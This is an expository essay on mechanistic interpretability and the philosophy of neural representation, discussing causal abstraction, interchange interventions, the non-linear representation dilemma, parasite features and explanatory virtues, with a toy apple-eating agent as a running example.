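The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information.

| Level | Question | Answer for the apple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the system computing, and why is that appropriate? | Which apples to eat, because ripe ones bring a reward |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Check whether the apple is red, and eat it if it is |
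| Implementation | How does the hardware carry out these steps? | With weights that connect the pixels to B and B to the output |

The levels are partly independent, because different algorithms can solve the same task and different hardware can run the same algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation of an artificial network, since they can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication. Researchers lack an account of the upper two levels.

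Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the tools a language model can use. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not fictions that are useful for prediction. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. This excludes correlations and explanations by purpose, such as saying that B fires because training gave it the function of indicating ripeness. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

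Not everyone uses the word "mechanistic" so strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses, the loosest of which covers all research on interpreting AI models. Some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early work. A well-known example is the discovery of "induction heads", which help a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B. Some attention heads find an earlier A, and others attend to whatever came after it. To meet the stricter standard, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into the prediction "B".

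Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Suppose a network adds *x*, *y* and *z* by first adding *x* and *y*. The explanation "it adds *y* and *z* first, and then *x*" is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the same output, but it gets the intermediate step wrong, so it is not explanatorily faithful.

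### Causal abstraction

Testing explanatory faithfulness requires comparing the steps of an algorithm with activations in a network. Causal abstraction is the main theory of how to do this. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables where a function calculates each variable's value from the values of others. The network's variables are its activations. An algorithm for adding *x*, *y* and *z* might have just one variable between input and output, S = *x* + *y*, with the output equal to S + *z*.

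The researcher first assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units in the network. Groups can't overlap, but some units may belong to none. For each group, the researcher also specifies how to translate its activations into a value of the variable. Together these translations form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also determine which intervention ω(*i*) on the algorithm corresponds to an intervention *i* on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

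τ(Run(network, *i*)) = Run(algorithm, ω(*i*))

for every such intervention *i*. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. The separate groups are an extra requirement, which makes this a "constructive" abstraction. They matter because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the equation alone doesn't tell us where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

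*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that a location L in the network holds *x* + *y*. Given the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the state at L and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 9 instead of 3. The network still gets *z* = 3 from the original input, so it should output 12. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses an algorithm to predict the result.

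An output of 12 would be weak evidence by itself, because each number in the second input is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the first. Replacing the sum of any two numbers would therefore add 6 to the output. A better second input is (4, 5, 0).

| What L holds | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 6 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 6 |
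| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 9 |
| *x* only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Even (4, 5, 0) does not distinguish between some of these hypotheses, so the full test uses every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the network has to give the predicted output for all of them. It also has to pass a similar test for the state that holds *z*.

Passing this test shows more about a network than a probe could. A probe might also read *z* from L, because activations at L can depend on all three numbers. But if the output always uses the *z* of the original input, any information in L about the other input's *z* doesn't affect the result.

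Geiger and colleagues also used the method on real models. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A known algorithm gives the right answer by comparing matching phrases and combining the results in a tree. A network based on BERT got 88% of new examples right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the tree. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

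If an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, we can tell what the network's states represent from the variables they correspond to. L represents *x* + *y* because it does the job that S does in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, find this approach natural, but it makes error harder to account for than it first seems. Suppose a network compares pictures and matches an algorithm perfectly, except that it treats one pair of different pictures as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresented that pair, but a second algorithm with this exception written into it would match the network even better, and relative to that algorithm, the network made no mistake. To say that it did, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse, perhaps because it is simpler or because the wider system treats the answer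 as an error. This is much like the disjunction problem for causal theories of content.

### From a causal role to an organisation

Interchange interventions test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Hu and colleagues focus more on how researchers come to propose one. They set out principles for inferring mechanisms, each about a different gap between the evidence and the claim.

Researchers who look for single units that respond to a feature will tend to describe the mechanism in terms of single units, and may miss information spread across a population. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task features from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those features. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat the choice of unit, direction, circuit or population as a hypothesis. The method of measurement also matters,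 since the results of activation patching can change with how researchers corrupt the input.

Next, researchers have to show that the network uses the information they can decode. Then they have to identify the state's causal role, which means finding out what operation it performs as well as whether it has an effect. B has a different causal role in each version of the apple agent, because it triggers eating in one and removes an obstacle to eating in the other.

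Even a complete list of roles leaves out how the roles depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in both halves of a motor planning area predicted the movement. The halves might have been maintaining their activity independently, keeping copies of the same plan, or relying on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. It took both results to suggest that either half can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

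The last principle is to check which parts of an explanation still hold under other conditions, such as a new training run. In language models, researchers have found that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. The explanation then holds at Marr's algorithmic level but not for particular units, and researchers may have to choose a different object of study.

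This is good advice that would have prevented some errors in the research on reward. But it assumes that experiments can eventually separate the right account of a mechanism from the wrong ones, and two recent lines of work cast doubt on this.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

The adding network would be easy to study if one group of units held *x* + *y* and another held *z*, but in trained networks, information about a variable is usually spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a map φ to turn a layer's activations *h* into an equal number of new variables. They swap some of these variables between two runs, then convert the result back into activations with the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention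 accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

Researchers usually require φ to be a rotation, which is a linear map, because they assume that networks encode information linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction and proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

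- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
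- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. The second holds almost surely for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, when they start training with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Every input produces a unique pattern of activations in every layer, so the pattern is enough to determine the input. φ can therefore put the value of the algorithm's variable in one place and keep all the other information in the spare units. After a swap, the inverse of φ gives a pattern of activations that makes the network produce the output the algorithm would have given, so φ is in effect carrying out the algorithm.

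For the adding network, this would mean that it adds *x* and *y* first, *y* and *z* first, and *x* and *z* first. Each claim would be true under some map, but none would show how the network differs from others that add correctly.

A proof that such maps exist does not show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some. They used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and began with a small network for an equality task, which receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For an algorithm that checks both pairs and another that checks the left pair first, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. Researchers would normally take that as evidence about where the network carries out each step. With nonlinear maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. For the algorithm that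 checks both pairs, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which only keeps a copy of the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The models had to name the person who receives it. Of the four sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Nonlinear maps still aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of the model's training. These results go further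 than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, but those who allow powerful maps can find any algorithm they like. The same problem arose earlier with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task on its own. Swapping activations was supposed to avoid this problem by showing what the network uses, but it no longer shows this once the map φ is powerful enough.

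### Forty-five thousand explanations

Problems can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and test each one.

One common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour without the rest, and then work out what each of its units computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The other approach is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate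 algorithms this way and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

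The 45,543 circuits are a smaller problem than they seem. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit as a separate network, which shows that it could compute XOR but not that the full network relies on it. A network with redundant parts will contain many such circuits. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they come from interventions on the whole network. Two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly, so the test can't be used to determine which one the network uses. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more node.

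This complicates Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that each model has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour for researchers to uncover. They may be right, but researchers would need a better test to recognise that explanation. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't provide one, because it relies on comparing an algorithm's steps with a network's activations. That comparison requires a map between the two, and the result depends on which maps we allow.

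### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. As with linear probes, the reason is that the network itself can easily use information in a linear format, while a complicated nonlinear map may extract something that no part of the network could. The Pythia experiments give this reply some support, because the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

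The restriction to linear maps may also exclude real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence, so no linear map can separate the same symbol in two positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no example of a nonlinear causal variable in a large pre-trained language model, but researchers who look only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

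In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a more damaging result, that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to their subjects, so that it continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". They then add one neuron, much like unit A, that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

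Suppose that this neuron is at −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and that the direction controlling the verb is at −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The two singular nouns then have the states (−2, −1) and (2, −1). A researcher chooses a new variable that lies at 45 degrees between the two directions and copies its value from the "woman" sentence to the "man" sentence. This adds 2 to both coordinates, so the state becomes (0, 1). The verb direction is now at +1, and the model writes "are". The verb changed because the swap moved the state along the verb direction, and the inert neuron affected only the size of that move. But the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent speaker of English does.

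The 2026 paper calls such a variable a parasite feature. Real models have many directions that separate inputs without affecting the task, even though nobody added neurons for that purpose. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in pre-trained models when they trained linear maps for two tasks, verb agreement and adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. So restricting researchers to linear maps makes false positives less likely but doesn't rule them out. It would help to check separately whether the information a swap transfers ever affects the output when nobody intervenes.

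### Predicting what happens next

If a map only memorises what to do with each input, it should fail on new ones. In one of the 2025 experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, where its accuracy was low. They accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and that generalisation should play a large part in such research. But their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, even when the model had random weights. A test therefore needs more than held-out examples of the same kind. Its inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm, as a change of names shouldn't matter to identifying who receives a gift.

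Geiger, Harding and Icard build their defence of causal abstraction on this idea. They accept the theorem and the conclusion that, on a permissive definition, a network implements a great many algorithms. But they deny that every true statement about implementation explains much.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equality task. A circuit could check whether the first pair matches and separately compute the final answer from all four items in one step, without ever checking the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, so a suitable map can recover the missing step. Under this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. To intervene on the first check alone, a researcher would have to change one of the circuit's values and also rewrite the function that computes the answer. Many people would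 say the circuit doesn't actually use the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about which explanations are good.

In their view, a good explanation usually has to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as they can tell "up" from "down". An algorithm that we can find only through a contrived map gives us no basis for such a prediction. They cite experiments in which locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly on variations of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price falls within a certain range, and one variation gives the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

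Part of their argument rests on how hard the contrived maps are to find. They write that the necessary interventions "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. That overstates the result, because learning failed for only one of the three algorithms in the equality task. For the other two, and for the task with names, the maps were nearly perfect. This doesn't undermine their main point, which is about prediction and not how easily a computer can find a map. But if a network can so easily count as implementing an algorithm, "the network implements this algorithm" is a much weaker claim than most researchers intend, and the explanation has to depend on the predictions.

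### When two interpretations are equivalent

Some of the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found may be the same explanation in different forms. To count them properly, we need to know when two interpretations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets us ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is.

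The method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question, so each variant should still use the same algorithm as the original. It then compares hidden states by measuring how well a linear map can turn one model's states into another's. If two models use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they use the same algorithm, neither kind of resemblance should be consistently stronger. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 0 when the algorithms differ and near 1 when they are the same.

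Sun and Toneva checked the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broad similarities.

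They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming who receives something. Earlier research had found that models solve this task the same way within each family but differently between the two. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some exceptions were unexplained, such as higher scores between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 medium. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that uses the same algorithm.

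Sun and Toneva's approach makes the problem of multiple explanations more manageable, but it depends on earlier choices. To make variants of a language model, researchers must already know which components don't matter, and the comparison assumes that linear similarity is the right kind of similarity to measure. The definition of equivalence also needs a limit on the maps between networks and algorithms. Without one, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies too, and networks that work in quite different ways would count as implementations of the same interpretation.

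## The view that the criterion depends on what the explanation is for

Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow, and that choice depends partly on what they want to do. Geiger, Harding and Icard wanted maps that help predict what a network will do with new inputs. Someone who only wants to change one of a language model's answers might not need maps that do this. Some philosophers think representation in general depends on purpose in this way. On their view, nobody can say whether an internal state counts as an explanatory representation without first saying what the explanation is for.

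### What the word lets scientists do

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that philosophers have been asking the wrong question about representation, and asks instead what the word lets neuroscientists do. Neuroscientists explain a great deal by talking about representations. Philosophers assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property. Richmond doesn't make this assumption, because a word can help scientists in other ways than by naming a property.

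Describing part of a system as a representation lets researchers use the structure of one thing as a model of another. If you found a strange computer on a beach, you could describe its voltages, but you would get further by thinking of them as 1s and 0s and looking for parts that behave like AND gates. Scholars did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears track the sun and the moon. When they disagree about how to model one part, a pin that moves in a slot, they argue about which astronomical relationship it represents.

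On this account, neuroscientists use the environment to model the brain. Suppose a mouse runs 30 metres east and 40 metres north, then runs straight home, a distance of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. If the mouse reliably finds such routes, the geometry of the field is a good model of what its brain does overall, which is to turn outward distances and directions into a way home. Researchers can also use the geometry to model the steps in between. The brain might update the way home after every stretch, or store all the stretches and add them up at the end. When researchers say that some cells represent distance and others direction, they specify which cells to compare with which part of the model.

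Richmond treats misrepresentation as a kind of simplification. Brain areas that recognise faces sometimes respond to things other than faces. A model that included every such response, even those due to boredom or too much coffee, would be more accurate but much more complicated, and no better at explaining why people recognise faces so well. Calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as one the model can usually leave out. Researchers may still want to include systematic errors, such as seeing a face in an electrical outlet, because these reveal how the system works.

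This suggests that whether we should treat unit B as standing for redness or ripeness depends on our purpose. If we want to know why the agent does so well in the first orchard, we can model B as a detector of ripe apples and ignore its ten mistakes. If we want to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, a redness detector is the better model, because it fits all 200 apples in the two orchards. We also don't have to decide whether B is "really" a representation or one of Ramsey's relays. Describing a system in terms of its environment is most useful when the system is complicated, and B is so simple that we gain little by describing it that way.

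Richmond considers this view a form of realism, although it may seem to imply that representations exist only in the minds of scientists. Biologists tend to agree that neither fish nor trees form a single natural category, yet an ecologist can still say truthfully that a fish population changed because the number of trees fell. In the same way, an explanation that mentions representations can be true even if the states it mentions have no special property in common. It only has to lead to an accurate model of causes in the brain.

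A lot depends on that condition. Richmond admits that structures from many different domains could model any given system, and says we should choose among them by ordinary scientific standards, such as how well a model fits with other models. But Sutter and colleagues showed how easily a flexible map can make an algorithm seem to match a network. Richmond replaces the question of what a representation is with the question of which models are accurate. This is progress because experiments bear more directly on the second question, but that question is also hard to answer.

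### A gloss on the mathematics

The philosopher Frances Egan holds a related view, which Richmond summarises. In her view, the scientific theory itself describes a system without mentioning representations, typically by giving the mathematical function the system computes. Statements about what the system's states represent are a "gloss" that helps scientists communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. For the apple agent, the theory would describe how B's activation depends on the pixels. That description is true in both orchards and would still be true if the agent were looking at traffic lights. "B represents ripeness" is a gloss for people who want to know how the agent feeds itself in the first orchard.

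Critics argue that this view is unstable. If content is only a gloss, the brain doesn't really represent anything, and Egan has in effect joined the philosophers who want to do without representations. If brain states do have content, Egan has merely offered another definition of it. To avoid this problem, Richmond describes what purpose the concept of representation serves for scientists, without saying what representation is.

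Egan's view is most convincing when we ask why most of the apples the agent eats are ripe. The answer needs the mathematics and the fact that red apples in this orchard tend to be ripe. Given both, it is hard to see what "B represents ripeness" would add to the explanation. The view fits large language models less well, because nobody has a mathematical description of most of what they do apart from the full list of weights. Researchers often start with the gloss, a guess about what a state represents, and use it to work out the theory of what the model computes.

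### Different standards for different projects

Pluralists think that several criteria are correct, each for a different kind of project. Baker and colleagues lean toward this view when they decline to rank their three levels. A pluralist might match projects to criteria as follows.

| Project | What a state must do | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the network for a new task | Carry readable information | Yes | Yes |
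| Change what the network does | Cause the behaviour | No | Yes |
| Explain a mistake | Be able to be wrong | No | Depends on what B stands for |
| Predict the effect of changing other parts | Belong to a mechanism we know | No | Only once we know the mechanism |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar idea about networks. They call explanations "value-laden" because the best one depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Someone who only wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who must guarantee that it is safe. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. "The agent eats ripe apples" is right about 90 of the 100 apples in the first orchard, which may be enough for a fruit grower who keeps the agent there, but it would be useless as a guarantee of what the agent will do in the second orchard.

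They also call explanations "theory-laden". For example, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, tools that break each pattern of activations down into a few directions from a very large set. This method assumes that networks store concepts as directions and that only a few are active at a time, even though it can seem to rely on the data alone.

Under pluralism, each project still sets a standard that a claim can fail to meet, so researchers whose evidence fails one criterion can't excuse the failure just by claiming to have used another. A probe that detects lies from a model's internal states may make a good alarm even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. The same probe would be poor evidence that removing those states would make the model honest. Researchers therefore have to say which project they are engaged in. Their choice doesn't change the facts, such as that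 B drives eating and A doesn't.

### What researchers say about a brain that responds to faces

Pluralism would describe researchers' practice well if they already moved between several well-defined criteria. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how precise the concept is in practice. They described brain experiments and asked which words applied, whereas Vilarroya had asked researchers to define representation. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, after excluding, among others, people who couldn't say what the survey had been about.

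Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three of these, "represents", "is about" and "identifies", imply that the brain activity stands for something, while "responds to" and "processes" imply only cause and effect. Favela and Machery included "carries information" to see which group it would resemble.

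| Study | What participants read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responded to faces | Little difference |
| Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| Function | The area's response alone, or also its place in a wider network | No effect found |
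| Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists were neutral about "represents" but accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information". Their answers about "represents" clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. Yet when the survey asked whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority said yes. Philosophers differed little from the others, except that they were less reluctant to speak of error. The results contradicted Favela and Machery's predictions that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and would be willing to speak of misrepresentation.

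Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, and they discuss two remedies. Scientists could reform the concept by specifying how a representation depends on what it stands for, how the brain must use it, and how it differs from a natural sign such as smoke. Or they could eliminate it and talk about causes and information instead, as the participants were already happy to do. Favela and Machery remain neutral, but they expect most scientists to prefer reform.

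They also warn that an imprecise concept leads to disputes that nobody can resolve. For example, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people think about a concept. Some neuroscientists think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concept, and others think it is incidental. But researchers could at least find out whether disrupting those areas impairs people's grasp of the concept, whatever they decide to call the activity.

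The results are weaker evidence against the more demanding theories than they first appear. Participants who gave a neutral answer may have been unsure what the word requires, or they may have thought they had too little information. The function study used words and diagrams to suggest that the area contributes to recognising faces, but it did not show participants what happens when someone disrupts the area or tell them what evolution selected the area to do. In the error study, participants may have dismissed a single response to a house as noise.

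The people who took part in the survey may not be typical, because Favela and Machery advertised it online and university servers blocked many of the 14,338 emails they sent. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists were in the United States. There were too few participants to compare subfields, such as molecular and systems neuroscience.

Richmond instead objects that experiments of this kind investigate what scientists think representation is, not what they use the concept for. Richmond would rather study what people infer from an explanation, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and colleagues have done for explanations that cite purposes and those that cite mechanisms. For example, researchers could tell one group that a unit "represents" red apples and another that it "responds to" them, and then ask both what the unit will do when a sunset makes a green apple look red. If the groups made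 the same predictions, the word "represents" would add little to the explanation.

### Explanations that are valid but not good

If explanations are meant to help people, a true and complete one can still be bad. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a full computational trace, which lists every calculation from an input to the network's output. The trace meets all the paper's conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, and it proves that the network gives this output for this input. But for a large model it would be impractically long, and reading it would hardly help anyone understand the model.

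To say what the trace lacks, they collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. They consider three of these especially important for choosing between valid explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts observations that nobody had when they came up with it. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(data | *E*) − k(*E*),

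where P(data | *E*) is the probability of the observations if *E* is true, and k(*E*) measures how complex *E* is. "The agent eats red apples and no others" gives the agent's 100 decisions a probability of 1, so the first term is 0. Suppose we made all the observations on a Monday and now add "except on Tuesdays". The first term is still 0, but the explanation has become more complex, so its score falls.

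The trace is not simple, because it compresses nothing. It is not hard to vary, since slightly changing one weight usually doesn't affect how well the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it makes no new predictions. That is true of the trace for one input, but anyone with all the weights can run the network on a new input and predict its output perfectly. The full list of weights is not in a form that people can grasp, though. This helps answer the earlier objection that such a list should be a better explanation than any remark about unit B. The list can be used to answer more what-if questions, but the remark lets a person answer some of them without a computer.

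Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams whose explanations of the same network both appeared valid but contradicted each other. They think the virtues do more than help the reader, and that the more virtuous of two competing explanations is more likely to be true. This may not hold for neural networks, because training rewards a network for right answers and doesn't guarantee that it reaches them in a simple way.

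In a stricter test they favour, called compact proofs, researchers use an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. For the network that adds three digits, they could find the exact accuracy by running all 1,000 inputs, but that takes the most work. A good explanation should let them cover many inputs at once and still prove a figure close to the true one. In 2025, nobody knew how to make the method work well for much larger models.

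### Whether people can understand what networks learn

The search for good explanations assumes that there are some for people to find, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems such as neural networks, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, this is true only of most of the important behaviour. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, but they think that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

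Evidence against it would be what they call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which people could never understand. Merely unfamiliar concepts don't count, because people can learn them. It is hard to tell an alien concept from one that nobody has explained well yet. The best evidence might be a state that reliably changes what a model does when researchers intervene on it, but whose effects people cannot learn to predict, however they are taught. If researchers kept finding such states in many models, even the weak form would become implausible.

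Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the principle also needs a more precise statement. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through an entire computational trace by hand, but we wouldn't say that they understood the network. If working through the trace counted as understanding, the principle would be trivially true. "Understandable" must therefore mean understandable through a good explanation, and whether the principle is true may depend on how simple a good explanation has to be.

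### Explaining answers without looking inside

We can explain why someone takes an umbrella by saying that they think it will rain, without knowing anything about their brain. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever believe that we can explain what language models do in much the same way. Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise their argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. When a model replies to a question, we say that it has answered, and we mean this literally. We are generally reliable at recognising answers, so we have good reason to think that we are right. But answering a question makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions. We therefore also have reason to think that the model has beliefs and intentions, and we don't need evidence about its mechanism to say so.

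One objection is that we learned to recognise answers reliably by dealing with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring from a system's human-level performance that it works as humans do. Cappelen and Dever can reply that they attribute beliefs to models and make no claim about mechanisms. But in people, answering usually comes with beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever need to show that it also does in a system built so differently, and our habits of speech are weak evidence for that.

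Behaviour can also mislead us about why a model succeeds. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are". A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would write "is", but would get many simpler sentences right. Researchers can expose this shortcut with carefully chosen sentences, without looking inside the model, so Cappelen and Dever could accept the point. Millière and Buckner recommend such tests but argue that interventions add something. In one study they cite, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. The unaltered model's outputs could not have shown which internal information its choice of verb depended on.

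But internal evidence is not always better. Millière and Buckner also describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. Asking the model well-chosen questions would have been a better way to find out what it believed than relying on these probes.

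Cappelen and Dever may therefore be right that we can explain an answer by citing a belief, without knowing anything about activations. Internal states could still help explain other things. Citing the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia answers "Why did the model say Canberra?" but not "How does the model retrieve the names of capitals?" Someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes about capitals also needs to know how it retrieves their names.

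### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess programmer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen around the board. Yet no state in the program stands for the idea that the queen should come out early. The program explicitly represents other things, and the habit results from how it processes them. If it represents the policy at all, it does so tacitly.

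Dennett also gave a general argument that some knowledge must be tacit. If a program had to consult a statement of a rule to follow it, and another statement to apply the first, and so on, it would never move a piece. At some point it must behave in the right way without consulting a statement. So a researcher could examine every explicit representation in a system and still miss something true and useful about what the system does.

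But the remark about the queen leaves a lot unexplained. Suppose the program scores positions partly by counting the moves available to its pieces. The queen has no moves at the start of a game and 27 in the middle of an empty board, so bringing it out tends to raise the score. The count of available moves, which is a state the program does have, would then explain the habit. The programmer could use this explanation to break the habit, by giving the count less weight early in the game, and to predict that the program tends to bring its bishops out early too. The programmer therefore needs to know about the count, though knowing about the habit is enough for the opponent.

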